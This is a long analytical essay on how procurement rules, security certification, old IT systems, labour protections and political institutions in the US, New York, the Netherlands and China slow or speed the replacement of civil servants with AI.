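Everyone who can stop the purchase works for the president, except Congress, GAO and the courts. A contracting officer who refuses to sign is an obstacle, but her superiors can give the file to another officer.

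Some AI avoids most of these steps. Vought's rules don't apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems, which are among the purchases a ruler would care about most. They also exclude common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. An agency may also get AI it didn't ask for. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, bought software to track building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot.

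### Thirteen purchases

The best evidence on how this process works for AI comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 purchases at VA, GSA, the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security. The purchases involved 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. GAO chose them for variety, so the findings can't be generalised to federal purchasing as a whole.

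Officials described six shared problems: too few technical experts, disputes over rights to data and software, slow timetables, unclear requirements, the difficulty of testing AI, and unpredictable costs.

VA leaders told GAO that awarding a contract under the FAR can take two years because of market research and an approval process that can itself take up to a year. They said that at this pace, agencies are no longer buying innovation. AI improves so quickly that a model chosen at the start of a two-year purchase would probably be obsolete by the time the agency received it.

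Officials at Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure for the US Army, had a similar complaint. The Army traditionally spends five years developing a system and then moves on to operating and maintaining it. AI doesn't fit that schedule because developers keep changing the models and someone has to keep testing them.

Hurrying caused problems too. The Pentagon first funded Maven, its targeting system, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. The contracts didn't clearly require weekly deliveries, so officials couldn't hold suppliers to them. Officials have been adding performance measures to later contracts.

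Agencies have turned down some AI tools because of their cost. Companies offered the Army targeting software for its new XM-30 infantry vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused and looked for a cheaper arrangement. VA abandoned a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts because it wasn't enough of an improvement to justify the extra cost. These were decisions about value more than delays, and a ruler who badly wanted to replace his staff might decide to pay.

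Much of the remaining trouble came from inexperience. The team behind Automated Decision Support, a VA system that helps assess benefit claims, struggled to write criteria for choosing a supplier because it lacked technical experts. Officials at every agency said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. None of the four agencies with purchases in the study systematically recorded what it learned, but all four agreed to start. If they do, later purchases should go faster than the ones GAO studied, because each agency can reuse what worked in its earlier contracts.

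### What "five weeks" means

FedRAMP was a well-known bottleneck. Its own review of the year (FedRAMP, 2025) described a "program operating in crisis" in late 2024. It had approved just over 350 cloud services in 13 years. Nearly 90 more were waiting, and it planned to complete only 50 in the coming year.

In the summer of 2025 GSA, which runs the programme, announced that approvals, which had taken over a year on average, now took about five weeks. That figure covers only the last part of the process. In a July progress report, FedRAMP (2025) gives it as the typical review time for services in its queue. By September, according to FedRAMP's review of the year, final review took less than 30 days.

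A service joined that queue only after its supplier had documented its security, an independent assessor had tested it, and a federal agency had agreed to sponsor it and approved it for its own use. These steps could take much longer than five weeks. FedRAMP's guidance was that agencies should register a service once they had scheduled the assessor's tests to take place within the next six months. FedRAMP estimated that the whole process would take two to three years for a new service, if it could find a sponsor at all. Without the final review, which took about a year, the process would still take one or two years.

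FedRAMP says the improvement came from moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog and from its board letting reviewers focus on giving agencies the information to judge risks for themselves. Reviewers had previously tried to eliminate all risk. GSA instead credited FedRAMP 20x, a new process that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks, but 20x had approved only four services by then, all in a pilot, and the five-week figure applied to the old process. Leaders could therefore remove most of a year's delay by changing priorities and accepting a less demanding review, without new technology or law.

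How much time a faster review saves depends on what else the agency is waiting for. Suppose a contract takes 24 months to award, and certifying the supplier's service takes 30 months, including 13 months of final review. If both run at once, the agency waits 30 months. Cutting the final review to one month reduces certification to 18 months, but the agency still waits 24 months for the contract, so it saves only six months.

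An agency that chooses a service FedRAMP has already approved avoids most of the certification time. In fiscal year 2025, FedRAMP counted 350 new cases in which an agency authorized a service based on an existing approval. The first agency to use a product may therefore wait years while the fiftieth waits weeks, so this friction does little to stop a few AI products from spreading through the whole government.

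### FedRAMP in late 2026

In August 2025 GSA announced that FedRAMP would give priority to AI chat services for federal workers. To qualify, a service had to be in demand at agencies, available through GSA's purchasing catalogue, and able to meet the requirements of the 20x pilot within two months. GSA admitted that this would delay FedRAMP's other projects.

Approval took months even for services given priority. FedRAMP (2026) opened a pilot for services that need a moderate level of security on 18 November 2025, with places for AI services and a few other groups. The first approvals came three and a half months later, on 6 March 2026. A government shutdown had paused some of FedRAMP's work for six weeks earlier that autumn.

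FedRAMP's 20x left the pilot stage in June, according to *Propelling Change* (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP now sorts services into classes, and Class C roughly matches the old moderate level, which was the most common. FedRAMP had hoped to let suppliers apply for Class C under the new process by the end of March, but applications opened on 31 August. The search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification in the autumn, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). ChatGPT and about a dozen other services already had pilot versions of the certification, and nearly 100 products, including one from Anthropic, had started the process. FedRAMP acknowledged that its progress had sometimes felt "overwhelmingly fast" to people in government, but the first full certification of any kind came more than 17 months after the announcement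 of 20x.

In late November FedRAMP's marketplace listed 557 certified services, over 200 more than two years earlier. Only 37 were certified under 20x, so most of the growth came from the old process. The old process will stop taking new applications after 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*. FedRAMP says existing certificates will last until at least the end of 2028.

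The fast route isn't yet open to the most sensitive systems. These fall under Class D, which replaces the old "high" level and covers services whose failure could be catastrophic, including many in law enforcement and emergency response. In July FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D in late 2026 and open it formally in early 2027. In October it was still asking for comments on the pilot's rules. In the meantime, suppliers can get AI for police work approved through the old process, but it benefits less from the reforms than AI for office work does.

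Staff shortages could slow approvals again. FedRAMP called its ability to hire and keep qualified people its biggest risk, and in September 2025 it had nearly ten vacancies it couldn't fill because of a federal hiring freeze. If a government cuts its workforce before AI can do the work, it may lose the people it needs to approve the AI.

Suppliers used to need approval for significant changes to a certified service, and an industry group complained in 2023 that this took four to twelve months. FedRAMP has since moved towards letting suppliers make changes and notify their customers. If a supplier can put a better model behind an existing service this way, an agency might be able to automate a job without buying or certifying anything new. Switching to a different company's model is harder, and the Pentagon had to recertify systems when it dropped Claude.

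### Faster contracts and lost safeguards

Agencies have also found ways around the two-year contract. The simplest is to order from an existing one. GSA launched the OneGov programme in April 2025 to negotiate purchases for the whole government, and by August it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An agency that uses one of these agreements doesn't have to find suppliers and negotiate a price from scratch.

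The disadvantage is that the agency has less say over the terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help communities plan for natural disasters, but found that it would miss important deadlines if it awarded a new contract. It ordered through GSA's catalogue instead, and officials told GAO that the existing terms didn't let them require the supplier to keep testing the system after the award. FEMA had retired the system by February 2026. GAO doesn't give the reason, so the lack of testing may not have been the cause. But an agency that replaced caseworkers with AI bought on such terms might have no contractual right to make the supplier check whether the AI was getting worse.

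*Other transaction agreements* go further, since the FAR generally doesn't apply to them. Congress created them to attract companies that don't normally work for the government and dislike its accounting rules and claims on their intellectual property. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed one each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to speed up its use of advanced AI. It could spend up to $200 million under each agreement.

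A normal contract includes standard protections, such as clauses that let officials examine a contractor's costs. Under an other transaction agreement, officials must choose which protections to include, and GAO has warned that such agreements can reduce accountability and transparency. Losing bidders also have fewer grounds to protest. The Pentagon can use these agreements for research and prototypes and then, under certain conditions, for production, so a system that began as an experiment may enter regular service without going through the normal purchasing process.

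Congress can still close this route. In October 2024 it let the Department of Homeland Security's power to make new agreements of this kind lapse, and a year later the department, which runs border control and much of federal law enforcement, was still trying to get it back. A legislature can therefore keep some friction in place by letting such powers expire.

In April 2025 the president ordered officials to rewrite the FAR, the standard federal purchasing rules, and keep only the parts that are required by statute or essential to sound purchasing. Agencies received the new text before the formal process for changing regulations was complete. GAO noted a year later that most agencies had stopped following the old provisions. Emergency purchasing rules are looser still, but the president did not need an emergency or a vote in Congress to make this change.

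By late 2026, an agency can get a popular chat service, which mainly assists staff, in weeks or months, but may still need years to get a custom system that decides claims. General models are becoming able to do casework with little customisation, however, so the assistant an agency has already bought may eventually be able to do the whole job. The agency would then have to meet the testing rules for high-impact AI, but it would not have to go through a two-year purchase.

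### Old systems and poor data

A contract and a security certificate don't help much if the AI can't reach the agency's records. Many agencies keep these records in old systems that other software can't easily connect to. In 2019 GAO identified the ten federal systems that most needed modernisation, which were about 8 to 51 years old. Some used COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that fewer and fewer programmers know.

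AI is getting very good at rewriting old software. Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that Claude converted Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code from one language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. At that rate, a system of 10 million lines would take about seven months, or less if several teams worked at once. Agencies have often spent many years on such projects.

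A benefits system would be harder to convert than Bun, whose developers could test the new version by running programs and comparing the results with those of the old one. An agency may not have a complete set of tests, or even a reliable description of what its software is supposed to do. Decades of legislation may survive only as special cases in the code, written by people who have since retired. If a payment rule looks like a mistake, somebody has to find out whether it is one or whether a court once ordered it.

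The agency also has to keep paying people while it changes systems. A cautious agency would run the old and new systems side by side and compare the results. For a tax system, that could mean waiting through a full filing season. The checking might take a year even if the programming took only 11 days. The new system would then need its own authorization to operate.

New code doesn't correct bad data either. If two agencies spell a man's name differently or disagree about his date of birth, the discrepancy will remain in a modern database. Data can also be accurate but unsuitable. FEMA bought a model that judged storm damage from aerial photographs, and officials found it had trouble telling types of housing apart. They expected it to make more mistakes in regions that looked different from its training images. They also couldn't share its results with other agencies and state governments,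 because FEMA hadn't obtained the necessary rights when it signed the contract.

Old computer systems can delay the adoption of AI even where security approval is less centralised, as in Britain. Britain has no close equivalent of FedRAMP's certificate. Suppliers in its G-Cloud catalogue describe how they meet published security principles, and each department decides whether that is good enough. But the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that an estimated 28 percent of central government systems were out of date, and that 21 of the 72 highest-risk ones had no funding for repairs. A minister can waive a purchasing rule quickly, but replacing these systems would take much longer.

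An AI agent that can use a computer as a clerk does could type into the screens of an agency's old system without anyone having to change its code, and the best models are already good at this. The agency could then replace its clerks years before it replaced its software. This wouldn't improve the records, though. A clerk who has worked with a database for twenty years knows which entries to distrust, and if she leaves before anyone writes that down, the AI may treat those entries as correct.

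## Civil service protections, unions and quiet resistance

A clerk who knows which entries in an old database are wrong can make herself harder to replace by not sharing that knowledge. State workers can also resist openly by using the laws that protect their jobs or bargaining through a union.

When officials have legal protection against dismissal, the state needs a good reason, such as misconduct, to fire them, and they can appeal. This helps them refuse improper orders, but it usually doesn't stop the state from abolishing their posts. *Collective bargaining* obliges an employer to negotiate with a union over working conditions, which may include new technology. If the employer acts without negotiating, the union can file a complaint or sometimes call a strike, although US federal employees can't legally strike. Officials can also resist informally, without relying on legal rights, by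 delaying, withholding what they know, or *working to rule*, which means following every regulation so literally that the work slows down.

### Why officials can resist

The political scientist Michael Lipsky explained the power of junior officials in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Police officers, teachers and welfare workers have more cases than they can handle properly, and no set of rules covers every situation, so they decide for themselves whom to stop, whom to help first and which rules to apply strictly. Lipsky argued that these decisions together are the policy the public actually gets. Managers need these workers to get through the work, so they can't punish every departure from instructions.

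Economists describe quiet resistance as a problem between a *principal*, who assigns a task, and an *agent*, who carries it out and knows more about it. Suppose a minister knows only that a disability claim takes between 60 and 90 minutes. A caseworker who could finish one in 60 minutes can take 90, and the minister can't prove that she is stalling. She then decides about 27 claims in a 40-hour week instead of 40. If everyone in the office does the same, its output falls by a third, although nobody has disobeyed an order.

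AI can reduce officials' information advantage over ministers before it replaces anyone. If an AI system works through the same claims as officials in a test, the minister gets an independent estimate of how long the claims take and how officials should decide them. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a later stage at Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. As computers took over routine decisions, discretion moved from caseworkers to the software's designers, who can also resist but are far fewer in number.

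Officials also use their power less than the theory allows. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), Brehm and Gates found that most American public employees worked hard and that sabotage was rare. Informal resistance can also help keep AI in use. Pentagon staff, for example, were slow to give up Claude when their leaders wanted it removed.

A slowdown can even reduce workers' leverage, if a ruler learns from it that he can do without some of their work. In December 2014 New York City police officers, angry with their mayor after a gunman killed two colleagues, almost stopped issuing tickets for minor offences. Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017) found that reports of major crimes fell slightly during the slowdown.

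### New York's LOADinG Act

New York State forbids public employers to replace their workers with AI. The ban is part of the LOADinG Act, which state senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in June 2023 to regulate automated decisions about the public. The job protections were added in June 2024, three days before the bill passed, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a history by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the law. The Empire Center, another critic, quotes a union officer who told lawmakers, "We need to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI systems."

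The final text of the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023) allowed state agencies to use automated systems in decisions about benefits or rights only under "meaningful human review" by trained people with the authority to change the result. It also prohibited any use of these systems that would cause employees to lose jobs, hours or pay, or that would take over duties they already performed or would ordinarily perform in future.

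Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2024, but most of it was not due to take effect for a year. The legal newsletter Byte Back reported that on 14 February 2025 she signed an amendment that removed human review and kept the protections for employees. The bill from the New York State Senate (2025) confirms this but also shows that the job protection became weaker in three ways.

The amendment dropped the ban on giving future duties to a machine, so a new office could use AI from its first day. The original act applied to almost any program that supported or replaced human decisions, but the new version covers only "artificial intelligence systems" that directly affect the public, and excludes basic calculations and simple rule-based automation. A program as simple as Robodebt's might therefore fall outside it. The protection for state workers took effect on 1 July 2025 and now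 expires on 1 July 2028 unless the legislature renews it.

The act that Hochul signed in December 2025, as printed by the New York State Senate (2025), extended the protection to school districts and public universities but not to county and city staff, although accounts often say that it reached local government. In an apparent drafting mistake, the clauses on school districts banned the transfer of duties performed by employees "of the state", which would have left out most school employees.

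A further amendment from the New York State Senate (2026), which Hochul signed in February, corrected the wording and added counties, cities, towns and villages. It applied from the same date as the December act, so the union CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* gives 19 December 2025 as the starting date for all these workers, including those added later.

The December act had also brought back impact assessments and some human review to protect the public from bad decisions, but the February amendment repealed them. The Manhattan Institute points out that New York has now enacted rules on human review twice and repealed them both times before they bound any agency. The rules that protect jobs have survived each round of negotiation.

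The ban on transferring existing duties could be a strong barrier, because it applies even if nobody loses a job or any pay. The Manhattan Institute thinks it prevents AI from doing almost anything civil servants now do. But the institute found no reported disputes under the act, and no court or agency has yet defined "displacement". Complaints usually stay private until the state's labour board decides them, so some may be pending.

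A dispute in Nassau County suggests what union challenges to automation might look like. In September 2025 CSEA complained to the labour board that the district attorney's office was using automated systems to enter case data, which had cost its members overtime. A month later the union held a "Rally Against the Bot". The act didn't yet cover counties, so the union relied on its contract and on bargaining law.

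The act has a larger gap that a ruler who wants to be free of his staff could exploit. It stops an employer from replacing a clerk with a machine, but not with a more obedient clerk. Protection against dismissal has the opposite weakness. It covers the clerk but not her post, so the employer could still give her work to a machine. A clerk therefore needs both protections to refuse orders safely.

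### Agreements that cushion automation

Most other measures try to soften the effects of automation. In 2025 Pennsylvania and SEIU Local 668, a union representing many of the state's social service workers, agreed to set up a group of managers and employees to discuss generative AI. Such a group gives staff early warning and a chance to object, but consultation alone does not let them veto a system.

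AFSCME, a large union of public employees, adopted a resolution on AI in 2026 that can guide its negotiators' demands but doesn't bind any employer. California used an executive order, N-6-26, which the governor or a successor can revoke without a legislative vote. Neither creates a statutory ban like New York's. France has relied on a political promise. The Straits Times reports that the French government, which is giving all public employees an AI assistant, has said it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants.

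These weaker measures may still delay automation if managers want to avoid a fight. They offer little protection against a leader who wants one.

### How quickly federal protections fell

At the start of 2025, US federal employees had legal protection against arbitrary dismissal, union contracts and an independent board to hear their appeals. A comparison in The Straits Times implies that about 300,000 of them left that year, from a civilian workforce of more than two million. Many would have retired or changed jobs anyway, but about 154,000 accepted an offer to stop working and keep their pay for several months before they resigned. Protection against dismissal does not stop people from accepting such an offer, particularly if they expect to lose their jobs later on worse terms.

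The appeals system weakened at the same time. President Trump removed a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed employees, and for about half the year the board had too few members to decide cases. In January 2025 he also revived a plan from his first term to put officials who influence policy into a category now called Schedule Policy/Career. People in this category can't appeal to the board if their agency fires them.

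The Biden administration had issued a rule in April 2024 specifically to block Trump's plan for such a change, but it lasted less than two years. In February 2026, the Trump administration replaced it with a final rule that it expected to cover about 50,000 positions. That is only about 2 percent of the workforce, but it includes many of the officials best placed to delay or dilute an order.

The government ended union contracts faster. US law lets the president exclude agencies from collective bargaining if their main work concerns national security. In March 2025 Trump used this power on a long list of agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, which mostly provides health care and benefits. The department cancelled most of its union contracts in August, less than five months later.

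Unions won several early rulings but little lasting protection. Federal judges blocked the order on bargaining in April and June 2025 for unions that had sued, but appeals courts suspended both decisions while the cases continued. In July the Supreme Court let the administration go ahead with plans for mass layoffs that a judge in California had stopped.

In September another judge, William Alsup, ruled that the government had unlawfully directed the firing of thousands of recent hires. He didn't order agencies to take them back, partly because so much had changed since they left. Most of the other decisions were preliminary, so unions may still win some of the cases, but as with Robodebt, they may win only after the government has got what it wanted.

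None of these changes required AI, and they took between a few months and about a year, less time than it can take to buy a custom AI system. Labour law is therefore among the least reliable sources of a long delay, at least where the executive controls the workforce and is willing to fight in court.

### When the staff leave first

Job-protection laws are designed for an agency that installs AI and then dismisses the people it no longer needs. But a government can cut staff first, whether to save money or to punish a bureaucracy it distrusts. Ministers can then present AI as the only way to clear the resulting backlog. Because the jobs are already vacant, the AI does not displace anyone.

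It's unclear whether New York's act would allow this. It protects duties that employees "currently" perform, and an agency might argue that nobody currently performs the duties of a post that has been empty for two years. The Manhattan Institute reads the act more broadly, as ruling out a gradual transition through retirements. The ban on transferring future duties would probably have closed this gap, but it was removed in February 2025.

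A hiring freeze alone can shrink an office quite quickly. If 5 percent of 1,000 employees leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 774 remain after five years and 599 after ten. Employees have no dismissals to appeal, and the union loses members and dues every year.

Parts of this sequence have already happened in the US government. In February 2025 the Social Security Administration announced it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000, and later that year it expanded the use of an AI agent on its national phone line. Budget cuts left the Agriculture Department short of people to review AI, which made it harder to insist that people do the work, even though the cuts didn't prove that AI could do it.

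Cutting staff before a replacement is ready can also fail. In February 2025 the US government fired up to 350 employees of the agency that looks after its nuclear weapons, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. The General Services Administration later asked hundreds of former employees to come back. In both cases, managers found that they still needed people they had thought they could do without. As AI improves, managers may have less reason to rehire the people they dismiss.

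### The Dutch plan

On 26 October 2026 the Dutch government announced a plan to cut 25,000 full-time posts from central government by 2035. *Dutch government jobs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan should save 900 million euros in 2027 and 3.5 billion a year from 2035. Some departments could lose 45 or even 60 percent of their staff. The overall cut is about 15 percent of a workforce of 168,000. *Van der Burg plans to use more AI* (Darroch, 2026) gives 16 percent, which matches the count of 160,000 that other reports use.

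The Netherlands is also setting targets for cuts before it has decided how AI will help meet them. The government will not publish its goals and expected savings for AI until the first quarter of 2027. Parliament has passed non-binding motions that call for AI to raise government productivity by 20 percent. In NPO Radio 1's *Aantal ambtenaren moet binnen tien jaar met 25 duizend dalen*, the journalist Tom Lash objected that the government was taking the money away first and looking for efficiency afterwards.

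Eric van der Burg, the minister responsible, instead told van Trigt (2026), in *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*, that the government must invest before it can save. He gives the example of tax returns, which need fewer people if software does more of the checking. But Darroch reports that Van der Burg also accepts that greater efficiency can't make up for all the cuts, and that the government will have to reduce or stop some of its work.

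The cuts will probably affect the tax office and the UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits. According to Joop's *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante overheid*, both are already short of staff. The tax office often fails to collect everything it is owed, and people wait a long time for the UWV to reassess their disability benefits. Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public administration, told EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026) that Van der Burg overestimates AI, because much of this work involves direct contact with citizens and businesses.

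Recent history also gives reasons for doubt. Dagblad010's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026) reports that central government grew from about 139,000 officials in 2021 to 168,000 in 2025, although every cabinet in that period wanted to shrink it. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, noted that it grew by 3,934 full-time posts in the first half of 2025, when savings were already planned. These figures fit Marieke Blom's warning about rehiring after earlier cuts.

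In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, ministers attributed some of the growth to new tasks such as the energy transition, programmes to repair past failures, and a greater need for lawyers because of privacy rules and a rise in objections and appeals. The legal safeguards that let people challenge the state therefore also create government jobs. A parliament that keeps adding tasks and safeguards may undo the cuts even if AI works well.

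If the plan succeeds, central government will have about 143,000 officials in 2035, slightly more than in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Reaching the target would therefore not show that AI had replaced anyone. The plan also requires a net loss of only about 2,800 posts a year, less than 2 percent of the workforce, which the government might achieve mostly by not replacing people who leave.

In a debate reported by Dagblad010's *Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk* (2026), a large majority in parliament wanted a more effective government, but several members weren't sure what that meant. One asked what the government would stop doing with fewer officials. The cabinet has no majority and will need support from some of the other parties in the debate.

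### Why the police are exempt

The Dutch plan spares the police, the armed forces and the courts. Van der Burg told EenVandaag that they are exempt because the core task of government is to provide security. The exemption protects the posts of people whose leverage matters most in a political crisis, because they could refuse to use force against the public or could rule against the government. A democracy that wants to save money with AI is apparently reluctant to start with these posts.

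But the exemption protects these institutions' budgets without preventing changes in how they work. A police force can keep all its officers and still use AI to choose whom they investigate. The exemption is meant to maintain security rather than to keep officers who can refuse an order, so a later government could drop it if machines seemed to provide security more cheaply.

The Trump administration made a similar exception in 2025, when its order against collective bargaining let police officers and firefighters keep their bargaining rights. Two governments aren't enough to establish a pattern, but the exceptions fit Hume's view that even a tyrant has to keep his guards on his side. A ruler who cuts clerks and inspectors while protecting the police depends more on the police, at least for a time, so their leverage may grow while that of other state workers shrinks.

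Sharp thought resistance works best when many institutions refuse together. Police officers who won't fire on a crowd are in a stronger position if tax officials have stopped collecting revenue and clerks have stopped processing orders. If a government automates office work first, its police will keep their jobs for longer than the officials and clerks, but they may have to refuse orders without their support.

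## Whether authoritarian states face the same delays

The unions, judges and labour boards that can slow automation in New York have no real counterpart in China. The Communist Party controls the courts and the only legal trade union federation, so neither is likely to stop a city that wants to automate an office. If friction came mainly from such institutions, Chinese cities should already have replaced many of their clerks.

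### How DeepSeek spread

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, in January 2025. By early February, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, had connected R1 to its government computer systems to support more than 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Government Online. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had deployed DeepSeek by early March. *刷屏00后朋友圈的《模型一代》，对基层治理的启示* (王, 2026), a column on a Hunan news site, gives a university and industry count of 320 regions and departments that had connected DeepSeek or a similar model by June 2025. The two counts probably cover different kinds of bodies, so comparing them doesn't show how fast adoption grew.

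Party leaders encouraged the rush. In Zhengzhou, the city's Party chief told senior officials to master models such as DeepSeek and use them in making decisions, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025). Local officials depend on their Party superiors for promotion, so they can't easily ignore such advice.

But some of the speed had little to do with authoritarian rule. R1 was free, and an agency could run it on its own computers without a long purchasing process. The Pentagon gave most of its staff access to AI within months of its leaders deciding to. Thome found that early Chinese uses were mostly limited to customer and business services, and that many regions lacked the computing power and energy for more.

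### What the "AI civil servants" did

Futian, another district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" in February 2025. They ran on DeepSeek and did jobs such as drafting legal documents, correcting formats and picking out companies that might invest in the district. China Daily reported that auditing time had fallen by 90 percent, with error rates below 5 percent, but the district was keen to advertise the project.

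The press called the systems civil servants, but Gao Zeng, deputy head of Futian district's digital services bureau, said they would not replace human employees. In remarks published by Human Resources Online, he added that they could not make decisions independently. According to Sixth Tone, each system has a human "guardian" who answers for its mistakes. The guardian answers to her superiors, though, and a resident who loses a permit may have no way to hold her to account. Fear of blame may still make her check the output carefully, even if residents cannot take her to court.

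Futian released a second version in March 2026, built on the open-source agent OpenClaw. *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (Chen, 2026) describes how it handles changes to health permits. The first check used to take staff up to a full working day. The agent downloads and reviews seven types of document and gives staff an opinion within minutes, but staff still make the decision.

Shenzhen's public hotline works similarly. It receives about 60,000 calls a day, which dispatchers sort into more than 4,000 categories. The commentator 马江博说趋势 (2026) reports in *大变局！铁饭碗迎来新挑战* that AI suggests the right assignment 95 percent of the time and that a dispatcher must approve each one. If nobody checked, roughly 3,000 calls a day would go to the wrong place. New dispatchers now handle 1.73 times as many calls as before, so the city could in principle do the same work with about 42 percent fewer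 of them.

The clearest case of substitution comes from Yiyang, a city in Hunan. 王 reports that its system approves simple, frequent applications without an official and registered a company's charter vehicle in four seconds. Germany also allows full automation where the law leaves officials no discretion, so a democracy could go as far as Yiyang has.

*政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), written by the Chinese state research institute CAICT with Peking University, defines government agents as systems that make independent decisions and carry out tasks. It describes them as moving from trials to large-scale use. This account is hard to reconcile with Gao's assurance that AI employees only assist.

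### Whether posts disappeared

Accounts of these mainland systems report faster work but don't report smaller staffs. Hong Kong, which has its own civil service and legal system, offers better evidence of cuts. Its government expects to remove nearly 5,000 posts in the 2026–27 financial year, or between 2 and 3 percent of the total. Junior posts make up about 40 percent of the civil service but 57 percent of the cuts, while senior posts make up only 3 percent of the cuts. 马江博说趋势 attributes the cuts to technology, including an AI tool that translates and drafts documents. As with the Dutch plan, though, having fewer posts doesn't show that AI took over the work.

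China's leaders have a political reason to cut jobs slowly. Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026) found that private firms were cutting jobs quietly and avoiding mass layoffs to maintain stability. Cutting government jobs may be even more sensitive, because many young people see the civil service exam as a route to secure work, and most of its openings are in the junior posts that AI threatens first. A mayor whose superiors judge him on preventing unrest might keep some clerks he no longer needs.

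### Rules that no court enforces

In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and another central agency issued national *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. The guidelines tell government offices to keep AI in a "supportive" role and to avoid forcing staff to use it. County governments should generally use the models of the government above them instead of building their own. Offices must keep secrets out of unclassified models, and they may introduce AI into classified systems only "steadily" and on the terms of the national secrecy authority. Police and security agencies presumably keep much of their information in classified systems, so secrecy may delay AI most in the offices a ruler relies on for his safety.

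These limits are much easier to change than a statute. The Cyberspace Administration describes the guidelines as a basic reference that it will adjust as circumstances change. It also encourages experiments with agents and robots. Its list of safeguards against false output includes both human review and having several models check one another, so an office might be able to argue that a check by a second model was enough.

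Ordinary organisational problems that don't involve judges or unions also cause delays. In *人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放*, 王, 何 and 郑 (2026) studied Chinese local governments that were trying to build and share data for training AI. Officials often didn't understand the task, had no incentive to do it, lacked the skills, or were afraid of taking responsibility for a security breach. They describe these problems as reinforcing one another until the effort stalls.

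### Officials who report success

Leaders can order officials to use AI more easily than they can find out whether it works. Huashang Bao's *想用AI省事，结果差点翻车* (2026) recounts how a county official asked AI for four local cases to support a report that would inform new rules. Two were old stories from a neighbouring county, which the model had attributed to local companies. The other two involved companies that did not exist. He checked before submitting the report and spent a whole evening rewriting it.

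Other officials did not check what AI had written. In May 2025 a village official in Hunan sent residents an AI-written notice warning that serious cases of online criticism would lead to immediate detention, a threat with no basis in law. The notice caused a panic, and the township opened a disciplinary case against him. Elsewhere, an AI-simplified version of a policy document left out some of the conditions for a subsidy and gave the wrong deadline, so some residents missed the real one.

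Some offices used AI to invent the number of public services they had provided and the progress of local projects. Officials also told the newspaper that some places had made the rate of AI use a target in staff assessments. Such a target can raise usage figures without improving the work, since an official can meet it by asking a chatbot for reports that nobody needs. Hong Wenda, who works at a court in Hebei province, complained in the Party journal *Qiushi* in December 2026 that such writing was empty, and warned that untrue reports could distort decisions.

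Exaggeration can compound as reports move up the hierarchy. Suppose a village repairs 1,000 homes, and officials at each of four higher levels add 10 percent to the figure. The figure that reaches the capital is about 1,464 homes (1,000 × 1.1⁴). A model that summarises the final report will start from the wrong number, however capable it is.

Accurate records can also leave out a person's problems. 王 describes how a database may list an old man as receiving welfare and living in safe housing, so the system flags no risk. Only an official who visits him at home might learn that he can't afford his medicine or is too embarrassed to report a leaking roof. In the town of Lucheng, the government canteen stops serving lunch and dinner on the eighth of each month so that officials have to eat with farmers.

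False reports about AI could speed up staff cuts rather than delay them. If every department announces that its AI cuts working time by 90 percent, a leader who believes them might dismiss people whose work the AI can't yet do, and be left with an office that no longer functions.

### Whether AI gives an autocrat better information

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave this problem its usual name, the *dictator's dilemma*. People who fear a ruler tell him what he wants to hear, so he can't tell who supports him or what is going wrong. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) models how the flow of information to such a ruler breaks down, and treats the breakdown as a source of instability.

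AI might help an authoritarian leader get around his officials. A discussion on Truex's newsletter raises the possibility that machines could sift surveillance data in place of people who have their own interests. Shenzhen's hotline suggests how, since a leader who can have AI analyse 60,000 complaints a day no longer has to ask each department how satisfied the public is. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the labour that mass surveillance requires. Weak privacy law makes this easier because agencies can combine records with few legal obstacles.

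More data doesn't solve the problem if people change their behaviour when they know the state is watching. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reprints the abstract of a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", which argues that repression makes citizens hide what they think, so the data are less informative and AI trained on them performs worse. Farrell, Newman and Wallace warned in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make autocrats' decisions worse. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell used this argument against the historian Yuval Harari, who had claimed that AI favours authoritarian rule.

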